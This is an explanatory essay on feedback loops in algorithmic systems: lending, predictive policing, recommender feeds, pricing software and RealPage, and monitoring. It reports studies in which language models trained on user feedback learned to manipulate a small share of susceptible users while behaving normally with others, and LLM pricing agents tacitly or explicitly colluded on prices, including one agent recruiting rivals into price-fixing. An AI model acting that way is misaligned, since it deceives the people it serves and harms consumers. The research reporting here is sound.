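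### Outcomes nobody observes

A decision can change an outcome or prevent anyone from observing it. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists work on the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, tax and financial audits, content moderation and wildlife protection.

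The missing outcomes can outnumber the recorded ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, an American online lender, which issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications. Of the loans, 8,644 (about 16 per cent) ended in default. The default rate among all applicants would be about 2 per cent if every rejected applicant would have repaid, and about 89 per cent if none would have. The repayment records can't narrow that range. The amounts recorded for the two groups also aren't equivalent, because the figure for an issued loan is the amount after any reduction by the credit department, while the figure for a rejected application is the amount requested.

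Lenders often fill the gap with *reject inference*, which estimates how rejected applicants would have behaved from the behaviour of similar people who got loans. This assumes that the lender's records contain everything that influenced its decisions, so it fails if, for example, a clerk rejected people because of court judgments that aren't in the model's data. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) similarly concludes that data from a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and had 169 defaults, can't establish how large the correction should be. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while recall (the share of relevant cases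 that a model catches) collapses.

Testing has the same flaw as training. A lender that tests a new model on past customers is using people an earlier model rated as safe, so the results look too good. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, checked this with a sample of loans that a lender had approved at random. Reject inference improved predictions only modestly. Correcting the test helped more, and they estimate that using the corrected figures to decide how many applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8 per cent.

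Some systems avoid much of this problem because they can observe what happens after they reject an option. For example, a trading program can follow the price of an asset it decided not to buy. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* describes this approach on a cryptocurrency exchange. The program still can't observe how its own purchase would have moved the price.

### Paying for the missing outcomes

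A lender that relies only on its own model can keep making the same mistake. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* explains that if the model wrongly rejects a group, no member of the group gets a loan, so the error never appears in the data. One remedy is *exploration*, which means approving some applicants the model would reject, to learn whether they repay.

IBM Research (2021) measures the cost by scoring each decision 1 − c if the borrower repays, −c if the borrower defaults and 0 if the lender rejects the application. If c is 0.8, the lender breaks even when 80 per cent of borrowers repay. Suppose the lender rejects everyone in a group because its model predicts that 70 per cent of them would repay, and then approves 200 of them at random.

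| True repayment rate | Result of the 200 loans | Result of lending to 5,000 such people a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −20 | −500 |
| 90% | +20 | +500 |

To test the model, the lender gives up the profit on 100 good loans if the model is right, but discovers a yearly gain 25 times as large if it is wrong. Two hundred loans are enough to tell which is true, since the margin of error is about four to six percentage points.

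Exploration can harm borrowers as well as the lender. In the first case, 60 of the 200 borrowers default and may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record. The lender may also charge other customers more to recover its losses. But without exploration, in the second case, the lender refuses 4,500 people a year who would have repaid, and none of them can prove on appeal that they would have.

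The lender can reduce the harm by choosing applicants just below its cut-off and offering them smaller loans. In a South African field experiment, a lender encouraged its loan officers to approve randomly selected applicants whom it had narrowly rejected. The researchers found that the extra loans left borrowers better off on the whole. Applicants far below the cut-off would probably have fared worse.

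In a *random holdout*, the operator exempts a random share of people or cases from the system's decisions and compares them with the rest, as Twitter did with its chronological control group. This helps separate the system's effects from those of events that affect both groups, such as an election or a hard winter. However, it misses effects that spread from one group to the other. On Twitter, for example, people in the holdout still read posts by authors who tailor their posts to the algorithm.

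Randomising may be unacceptable if the decision is whether to release a prisoner or treat a patient. In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed an alternative that relies on some judges releasing more people than others. If judges receive similar cases, researchers can take the people a lenient judge released and have the algorithm detain more of them until its release rate matches a strict judge's. They can then compare how many of the people released by the algorithm and by the strict judge reoffended. The method can't test release rates above the most lenient judge's, because nobody observed what the people that judge detained would have done if released.

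### Predictive policing

Police software that predicts where crime will happen is the best-known example of a system whose decisions affect the data it later uses. The worry is that police find more crime wherever they patrol, which leads the software to send them back. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) showed with a simple model how this could happen.

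The model has one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn containing balls of two colours. Each day someone draws a ball and sends the officer to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The model assumes that each neighbourhood has a fixed crime rate, that patrols don't prevent crime, and that the officer learns nothing about the unpatrolled neighbourhood.

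If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn model tends to preserve whatever imbalance it starts with. If 70 per cent of past recorded crime came from one neighbourhood, that neighbourhood will, on average, keep receiving 70 per cent of patrols. If the rates differ at all, the result is more extreme. In an example from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, and almost every patrol eventually goes to the neighbourhood with the higher rate, though dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give it only 52 per cent.

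This shift can take a very long time. On the model's average path, starting from an even split, the second neighbourhood would receive 90 per cent of patrols only after the records for the first had grown about 3.5 billion-fold. The mix in the urn changes slowly because old balls are never discarded. If each year's records replaced the previous year's, the odds in favour of the second neighbourhood would grow by a tenth every year, reaching 90 per cent of patrols in 24 years. A larger difference in crime rates would speed this up, as would retraining more often on only the newest records.

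Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction. When the officer finds a crime, a ball goes into the urn with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's current share of balls. Each crime found in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood then counts for less, and the urn settles at the 52 per cent that matches the crime rates. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the runaway effect but doesn't remove it.

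Residents' reports can also introduce bias. According to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to go to the police.

Field evidence weakens one of the urn model's assumptions. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol, a commercial program that marks the riskiest 500-by-500-foot squares for each shift. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes PredPol predicted, which changed the squares officers saw. The program kept calculating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare places that had appeared on officers' maps with similar places that no longer appeared.

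Putting a square on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 squares. For those crimes, patrols tend to reduce the records that would bring officers back. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, which suggests that patrols add records of offences that officers discover by stopping people. Whether patrols lead to more patrols or fewer therefore depends on which crimes the software counts. Racial disparities in arrests also grew. For serious violence this was because arrests of White people fell, and for traffic incidents there was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people rose.

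The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) examined more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. Those differences could come from a feedback loop, biased records, real differences in crime or a combination. An earlier randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when the software chose the hot spots and days when analysts did. But Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine where police became concentrated after the software had been in use for a long time.

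A simulation of Baltimore over 300 days compared predictive policing with the traditional method of sending officers to places with many past crimes. Both produced similar feedback. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some versions of the simulation, the police concentrated on White neighbourhoods, contrary to the findings of earlier studies of other cities. A feedback loop seems likely wherever discovered crime guides patrols, but its size and whom it harms depend on local records.

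### Changing people instead of serving them

A feed can improve its predictions by learning a reader's preferences or by changing them to make them easier to predict. If she is equally interested in politics and gardening, the feed can guess which of two posts she will open only half the time. If months of political posts leave her choosing politics nine times in ten, it can be right 90 per cent of the time without serving her any better.

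*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, 2020) examined when a system will take this second route. In its test, one action gave less reward immediately but made the next step more rewarding. A system trained only on immediate reward should ignore the later benefit, but the system often learned to take that action when an outer process repeatedly copied the versions with the best results. In a simulated recommender, the same process produced larger changes in users' interests.

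A feed's formula may count only immediate reactions, as X's published one does. If the company also keeps whichever version retains the most users after several weeks, its trials can favour versions that change users, even though no engineer put that goal into the formula. Krueger and colleagues weakened this effect by moving the learning systems between groups of users, so that no system benefited from changes it had caused.

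Micah Carroll and co-authors proposed predicting such changes before release. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they used simulated users to estimate how a recommender would change people's preferences, and penalised changes outside a range they had defined as safe. Deciding what counts as safe is hard because even a chronological feed influences the people who read it.

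Field evidence that systems do this is weaker than the theory. The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, for example, does not show that the feed changed opinions in order to raise its score. Chatbots provide a clearer demonstration. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly have changed. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones.

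If a system changes what someone wants, it also changes the standard for judging its work. Suppose a reader would rate a local news feed 7 out of 10 every month for a year. If the system showed her a feed full of outrage instead, she would rate it 3 in January, but by February she would have acquired a taste for it and would rate it 9. She would then rate the local news 2.

| Total rating over 12 months | Local news | Outrage |
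|---|---|---|
| By her preferences at the time | 84 | 102 |
| By her January preferences | 84 | 36 |
| By her new preferences | 24 | 108 |

Most people would probably side with the January reader. But the numbers would look the same for someone who finds opera dull, takes a course and comes to love it. In that case, the later preferences seem to deserve more weight. A system that always followed earlier preferences would rule out much education, while always following later ones would reward any successful manipulation. Acting only when both sets of preferences favor it would protect people from manipulation, but would also keep their preferences from changing.

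Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They find that each either permits influence people would not want or is too cautious to be much use, and they propose no general solution. An operator can still ask how the change came about. The opera student knew what the course was for and could leave. The feed's reader could have refused if she had known in January what the feed would do to her tastes. Operators could therefore tell people about likely effects and let them reset what the system has learned.

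### Governing the inputs over time

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Once the Act's duties on high-risk systems apply, developers of these systems must remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. Article 10 adds a duty to examine training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs.

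These rules leave gaps. The phrase "continue to learn" clearly covers a system that updates itself after every click, but it may not cover a model that someone retrains each month and releases as a new version. The high-risk list includes credit scoring but generally not social media feeds, and it doesn't clearly include police software that scores places instead of people. A system may also change what people want without producing any output that a court would call biased.

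Operators therefore need their own rules for data. Adding a source can change a system as much as changing a weight. In the jurisdiction Jabri studied, the official in charge said the decision to add burglary had come about at random, and officers saw the same "All Crimes" label on their maps before and after. Before adding a source, operators should ask what it measures, who can manipulate it, and whether the system's own decisions will affect it. Sometimes they must also ask whose data it is, as with competitors' rents in pricing software.

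Under the GDPR, an organisation must also collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Suppose a lender collects phone locations to detect fraud, and an engineer later notices that they also predict repayment. Whether the lender may use them for scoring depends partly on how closely the two purposes are related, what people would expect and how the new use would affect them. A system that runs for years will produce many such discoveries, so someone has to check whether each new use is compatible.

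*Provenance*, the record of where data came from, should include how the system shaped them. A useful record gives the model version, the decision, the probability that the system would have made that decision, and whether anyone observed the outcome. Analysts can use the probability to correct some of the distortion. For example, if a type of applicant had a one in 50 chance of random approval, each loan approved that way can represent 50 applicants of that type. Without the probability, analysts can't distinguish a loan that the lender approved as an experiment from any other loan.

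Language models have made provenance more important because developers train them partly on web text that other models wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when successive models are trained on the output of earlier ones, they lose rare material first and then degrade generally. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this didn't happen if developers kept the original human data and added the new text to it. Discarding old records speeds up the loop, as it does in the policing model.

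Deletion is difficult for the same reason. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances and generally forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. But erasing a record from a database doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app, to delete both users' pictures and the models it had built from them. An operator can prepare for erasure requests by splitting its data into, say, 20 portions, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions. It then needs to retrain only the model that used the erased record.

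Deleting all records on schedule would also destroy the evidence an overseer needs to tell whether a system has changed its own data. A lender could avoid this by keeping records of its randomly approved loans longer than other records, with names removed and access restricted. These loans are few, and their records show how applicants behaved when the model did not choose them.

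## Whom the system serves

A lender collects records from its borrowers and uses them to earn money for its owners. Most continuously running systems likewise involve several parties, who often want different things. Knowing that a system helps its users is therefore not enough to tell whom it serves, because someone else may pay for it, and it may make decisions about people who never use it.

### A map of the parties

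An overseer can ask of any system who sets its objective, who pays, who uses it, who supplies its data, whom it makes decisions about and who bears its side effects. The table lists the answers for X's feed and for the software of RealPage, a Texas company that recommends rents to landlords across the United States.

| Role | X's feed | RealPage's rent-pricing software |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the objective | X | RealPage, with some settings chosen by each landlord |
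| Pays | Advertisers and subscribers | Landlords |
| Uses the system | Readers | Landlords and their managers |
| Supplies data | Readers and authors | Landlords, mostly from tenants' leases and applications |
| The system decides about | Authors, whose posts it ranks, and readers, whose screens it fills | Tenants and people looking for a flat |
| Bears side effects | People outside X, such as the target of a false rumour | Tenants in buildings that don't use the software, and rival software companies |

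A reader who dislikes X's feed can leave, which costs X some advertising revenue. A tenant doesn't use RealPage's software, may not know that her landlord does, and can get away from it only by moving. Even then, higher rents nearby may let her new landlord charge more. RealPage could therefore keep all its customers while tenants grew unhappier.

### Writing several interests into one system

An operator that wants to serve several parties can combine their interests in a weighted sum. Suppose the staff of a food delivery app score each version of its restaurant ranking from 0 to 100 on how well it serves diners, chain restaurants and independent restaurants. They give the three scores weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

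| Version | Diners | Chains | Independents | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 70 | 60 | 50 | 63.0 |
| B | 78 | 80 | 20 | 67.0 |
| C | 74 | 68 | 45 | 66.4 |

Version B has the highest total, although the independents lose more than half of what they had. Someone who saw only the total would think the app had improved by 4 points.

A *minimum guarantee* is a level below which no version may push a particular party. If u stands for each group's score, the app could choose the version with the largest

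0.5 × u(diners) + 0.3 × u(chains) + 0.2 × u(independents), provided that u(independents) ≥ 45

The app must now reject B and choose C, which lowers the total by only 0.6 points. Its staff could have got the same result by raising the independents' weight from 0.20 to 0.22 and shrinking the other weights in proportion. But a later version that gave diners and chains 85 each and cut the independents to 15 would still win under those new weights, whereas the guarantee would block it.

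Guarantees protect only the groups that someone has named. For example, new restaurants could almost disappear from the ranking while independent restaurants as a whole stayed at 45. If the operator sets several guarantees too high, no version will satisfy them all, and someone has to decide which to relax.

A constraint can also apply to what the system shows instead of how well each party does. In 2019 Sahin Cem Geyik and colleagues at LinkedIn described a rule that keeps the gender mix near the top of the company's recruiter search results close to the mix among all qualified candidates. In a trial, the rule nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results, and the company's business measures did not get worse.

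Operators can also leave the shared formula alone and give each person separate controls, such as a mute button or a chronological feed. These controls suit differences in taste. But a diner who hides chain restaurants changes only her own screen, so she can do little to help independent restaurants.

### Pricing algorithms and competition

Pricing software usually serves the seller. It is designed to maximise the seller's profit, and it accounts for buyers only as people who might go elsewhere. Buyers are normally protected because a rival can offer a lower price, so economists have asked whether pricing algorithms might learn to stop undercutting each other.

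Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market. In the main version, two firms sell similar products, and in each round both choose one of 15 prices. Each firm uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how much each price seems to be worth in each situation. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so the table has 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After every round the algorithm updates one entry:

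Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here, s is the situation, a is the price chosen, r is the profit earned, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. The last term is the value of the best price a′ in the next situation. The learning rate α sets how far the new estimate moves from the old one towards what the firm has just experienced. The algorithms often pick prices at random at first, and less often as they learn. They can't send each other messages, and nobody has told them to cooperate.

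The researchers measured the outcome with

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the firms' average profit, π_N their profit under ordinary competition and π_M their profit if they priced together as a monopoly. If competition would give a firm 100 and monopoly 150, a profit of 140 gives a Δ of 0.8. Pairs of algorithms typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. Three firms reached about 0.64 and four about 0.56.

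To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and both gradually returned to the old level over the next few rounds, which made the original cut unprofitable. Human cartels deter cheating in much the same way. The researchers found similar behaviour when the firms had different costs or faced different demand.

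The best-known evidence from a real market comes from petrol stations in Germany, which must report every price change. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, the researchers used adoption across a station's whole brand, since a head office is unlikely to buy software because of conditions at one site.

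Adoption raised margins only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose only if both adopted, by 28 per cent according to a 2020 version of the study by Assad and colleagues. Better demand forecasts alone should also have helped stations with no competitor, so this suggests that competition had weakened. Margins took about a year to start rising, which is consistent with algorithms slowly learning not to undercut. But the researchers couldn't examine the software or tell whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier. In a summary, two of them, Clark and Ershov, concluded only that adoption "may have softened competition".

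Language models need much less time to arrive at high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave pricing agents a plain-language instruction to maximise long-run profit and showed them the results of earlier rounds. In an early version of the experiment, pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with 21 repetitions for each instruction, and settled well above the competitive price. Small differences in wording affected prices. Agents warned against undermining profitability charged more than agents told that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war, and further tests indicated that this aim helped keep prices up.

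*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that LLM agents also differ from Q-learning in that they can work in many environments from ordinary instructions. If rival agents can write to each other, they may also make an explicit deal. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited three competing agents into a price-fixing arrangement in a simulated vending-machine business.

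### Do the simulations transfer to real markets?

Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the Q-learning algorithm works in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) and saw no immediate reason for alarm, partly because it learns slowly. The algorithms in the 2020 experiment needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. That would take more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day, and about 19 months for one that changed them every minute. Costs, products and competitors would have to stay the same throughout.

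A company could train its pricing algorithm in a simulation before using it. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn tried something similar in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), by training algorithms together and then matching them with rivals they had not trained with. The algorithms stopped cooperating and priced competitively, apparently because they had adapted to one particular opponent. When the researchers restricted the algorithms to simpler strategies, however, prices stayed high even against new rivals.

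The language-model results answer the objection about speed, but they come from small artificial markets with few sellers and stable demand. The German study covered a real market, but the software was hidden from the researchers. Prices can also rise without the software learning to cooperate. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that if one retailer can respond to price cuts much faster than another, the slower one gains little by cutting its prices, and both may charge more.

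There is fairly good evidence that pricing software can raise prices, but only thin evidence that independent algorithms have learned to collude in a real market. The difference matters legally because American antitrust law generally punishes high prices only if competitors agreed on them, so algorithms that reached the same prices separately might break no law. In the RealPage cases, however, prosecutors could point to contracts that competing landlords had signed with a single company, which held their data.

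### RealPage

The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) lists the data landlords contributed: rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and estimates of future occupancy. Much of it came automatically from the software they used to collect rent and manage buildings. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, who also sued, landlords submitted data every day and received recommendations based partly on their rivals' information.

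A landlord can look up a rival's advertised rents online, but she normally can't find out that the rival is giving new tenants a free month or expects 20 empty flats in June. Knowing either might tempt her to lower her own rents.

Prosecutors alleged that the software's design also pushed rents up. It calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' figures, and it would recommend a price above the ceiling but never one below the floor. An auto-accept feature could apply recommendations without anyone considering them. RealPage also ran meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategies.

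If the allegations are right, landlords collected higher rents from tenants, and RealPage gained customers. The settlement with landlords that a court approved in October 2026 uses estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. That is roughly $30 to $195 a month on a rent of $1,500. In 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the average cost at $70 a month for each flat priced this way. The first estimate was made for a lawsuit and the second by a government that was suing, and the landlords who settled deny wrongdoing.

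In independent research, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using rent-setting software raised rents more than others in booms but lowered them more in slumps, which helps to fill empty flats. They also found that when more buildings in an area used the software, rents rose even in buildings that didn't.

### What the settlement controls

Under the federal settlement, RealPage's software generally may not use other landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in force. Its existing models may distinguish between states but not between cities, and future models must not distinguish even between states.

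The price limits must now be symmetrical. If a landlord lets the software go 5 per cent above a ceiling of $2,200, to $2,310, the software must also be able to go 5 per cent below a floor of $1,800, to $1,710. The landlord sets that percentage, and RealPage may not reward anyone for accepting recommendations or pressure anyone to accept them.

A monitor, chosen by the Department of Justice and paid by RealPage, will check compliance with the settlement for three years and report annually. The department can extend the monitor's term by up to 18 months. It can also inspect the code and ask for documents on how the software sets prices and how that process has changed. The restrictions last seven years, although the department can end them after four. During the first five years, it can ask the court for more restrictions if it decides the settlement has not fixed the problem.

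These are unusually strong oversight powers, but they mostly concern what goes into the software. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) objects that RealPage can still collect the data and give all its customers the same pricing rules. For example, RealPage could recommend a 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a city. Each landlord could then safely raise rents by 10 per cent, knowing that competitors had probably received the same advice, and no one would have used a rival's data.

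The institute also found the wording ambiguous. The settlement bars data from "unaffiliated" properties, which could mean only buildings outside RealPage's customer base. RealPage's customers could then keep pooling current data as before. The department's explanation supports the stricter reading, because it describes recommendations based solely on a landlord's own data and public information. But a company has good reason to prefer the looser reading, so the institute wanted the text clarified.

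Its most useful suggestion was that the department keep watching rents in the affected cities and reopen the case if they stay above what they would be under competition. That level is hard to estimate, but a monitor who checks only data and features could approve software that still overcharges tenants.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reported that North Carolina was continuing its own case. Eight other states are also still suing, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) announced on 2 October that a court had refused to dismiss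 their suit.

On 15 October a court in Tennessee approved payments of $359.9 million by 41 landlords to settle tenants' claims. After lawyers' fees and expenses, about $222 million remains for tenants, less the cost of contacting and paying them. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, quotes a legal expert who calls the approval "not the final word necessarily". Tenants' claims against RealPage and several landlords continue.

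A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial, according to *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* (Monterose, 2026). A federal court has temporarily blocked part of a New York law against using software to fix rents, and *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (Monterose, 2026) reports that RealPage is asking the court to keep that block in place.

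### Serving someone else without new code

An overseer who reviews only changes to the software can miss a change in whom it serves. Suppose two neighbouring apartment buildings have different owners, and each uses software that maximises its owner's total rent. If one building raises its rents, its owner loses some tenants to the building next door. If one company buys both buildings, it keeps those tenants, so the same formula, applied to the combined total, now recommends higher rents in both. Under the RealPage settlement, the software could also use nonpublic data from both buildings, because they belong to one owner. Merger law may prevent large purchases like this, but small ones rarely attract attention.

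A new revenue model can have a similar effect. A shopping site might rank products by the probability of a purchase and charge shoppers a yearly fee. If many shoppers regret what they buy, they stop paying, so the site has a reason to fix its ranking. If the site replaces the fee with a commission from sellers, the same ranking earns money from purchases that shoppers regret. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, raised a related concern in 1998, writing that they expected search engines funded by advertising to favour advertisers over users.

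A new customer may also want a prediction for a different purpose. The hospital software that predicted patients' costs was a poor guide to who needed extra nursing, but an insurer setting next year's budget wants a prediction of costs. If an insurer used that prediction to decide whom to avoid covering, it would exclude the sickest patients, the people the software was meant to help.

An operator that keeps a Reward Report could add a sale, a new source of revenue and a new kind of customer to the events that prompt an early review.

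### Duties of loyalty

A duty of loyalty requires someone to put another person's interests ahead of their own, as a lawyer must for a client. Jack Balkin, a law professor, has proposed that companies holding people's personal data should owe them a similar duty. The clearest evidence that such duties work comes from finance. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, in American states that impose the duty on brokers and states that don't. They found that the duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point.

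Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that this carries over to a social media company, whose directors already owe duties to shareholders and whose profits may depend on things its users would object to. A broker also has one client in each sale, while a feed has readers, authors and advertisers with conflicting interests. In rent pricing, the duty could even make matters worse. RealPage's clients were landlords who bought the software to earn more rent, so a duty of loyalty to them would not have helped tenants. The law would therefore have to name the people the system makes decisions about as well as the people who use it.

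### Letting users choose the ranking

Users can protect some of their interests by choosing how a system ranks things for them. The experiments with alternative feeds showed that people can see less outrage and still enjoy the service almost as much. EU law already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling.

Controls don't always do what users expect. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, studied recommendations to more than 22,000 YouTube users for a 2022 report. It estimated that clicking "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, compared with 11 per cent for "Not interested". Even a control that works perfectly protects only the person who uses it. A tenant has no settings to change, and someone harmed by a rumour can't change the settings of the people who read it.

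### Giving affected parties a say in the weights

Affected parties can also help set the weights. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described one example, WeBuildAI, in 2019. A non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh needed to decide which charities should receive donated food. Donors, volunteers, charities and staff compared possible deliveries, such as one to a nearby charity and one to a poorer neighbourhood farther away. The researchers used each person's answers to build a model of that person's priorities.

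For each donation, every model ranks the charities, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule, as *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains. With three charities, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Suppose the four groups rank the charities as follows.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | A | B | C |
| Volunteers | A | B | C |
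| Charities | C | B | A |
| Staff | B | C | A |

A gets 4 points, B gets 5 and C gets 3. More groups rank A first, but B wins because no group ranks it last. The groups need not count equally, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give each group's ranking.

Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt their models represented their beliefs, and that the resulting system distributed food more fairly. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites this project as evidence that people trust a system more when they understand how and why it uses data. It also warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing.

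Keeping people involved is a serious problem for a system that runs for years. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a project on public budgets, residents help set the weights of an allocation rule before it runs, and they can meet again after each budget round. A feed or a pricing program has no such break, so its operator would have to keep finding people with the time to revisit the weights, and those who keep coming may differ from those who stop. *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that staying away can itself be a way of taking part, so an operator shouldn't treat an empty meeting as consent.

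Organisations can represent the people a system affects. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a municipal decision system, included the staff who ran it and also brought in ombudsmen and civil society groups because they help protect citizens from harm by public services. Such organisations see patterns across many complaints and can take part regularly, though the citizens they speak for may not have chosen them.

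The main weakness of participation is that the operator can ignore it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* acknowledges that although many people can contribute parts to its systems, the researchers assembled and ran them centrally. Even the lung committee, which included patients and had asked the public about its weights, could not stop the board from changing them. Tenants might get more from a right to block a change, or to force a vote on one, than from another survey. Landlords have no commercial reason to grant either right, so it would probably take a law.

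### Disclosure

Disclosure is cheaper than the other remedies and leaves the operator in control of the system. New York now requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A shopper who sees the notice can compare prices elsewhere, but she doesn't learn how much more she is paying, and the notice is of little help to someone who can't buy elsewhere.

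Information can also help the wrong party. When Chile made petrol stations publish their prices online, Fernando Luco found that margins rose by about a tenth, probably because stations could monitor competitors' prices more easily. The increase was smaller where more drivers looked up the prices. Felix Montag, Alina Sagimuldina and Christoph Winter found that a similar rule in Germany lowered margins, especially where local radio stations told drivers about cheap petrol.

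## Monitoring a system in operation

Disclosure describes a system at one point in time. Finding out whether the system still works later, and how it is affecting people, requires *monitoring*, the repeated measurement of a system in use. Software that warns hospitals of sepsis is one example. Independent researchers have tested it several times and often found it weaker than its maker had reported.

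### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company whose software stores patients' records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

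| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's *sensitivity*, the share of sepsis cases in which it raised an alert, was 33 per cent (843 out of 2,552). Its *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that were right, was 12 per cent (843 out of 6,971). Doctors had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients it correctly flagged, and for those who received them the alert probably added little.

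Researchers often summarize the performance of a sepsis prediction model with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients, while Epic's own documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

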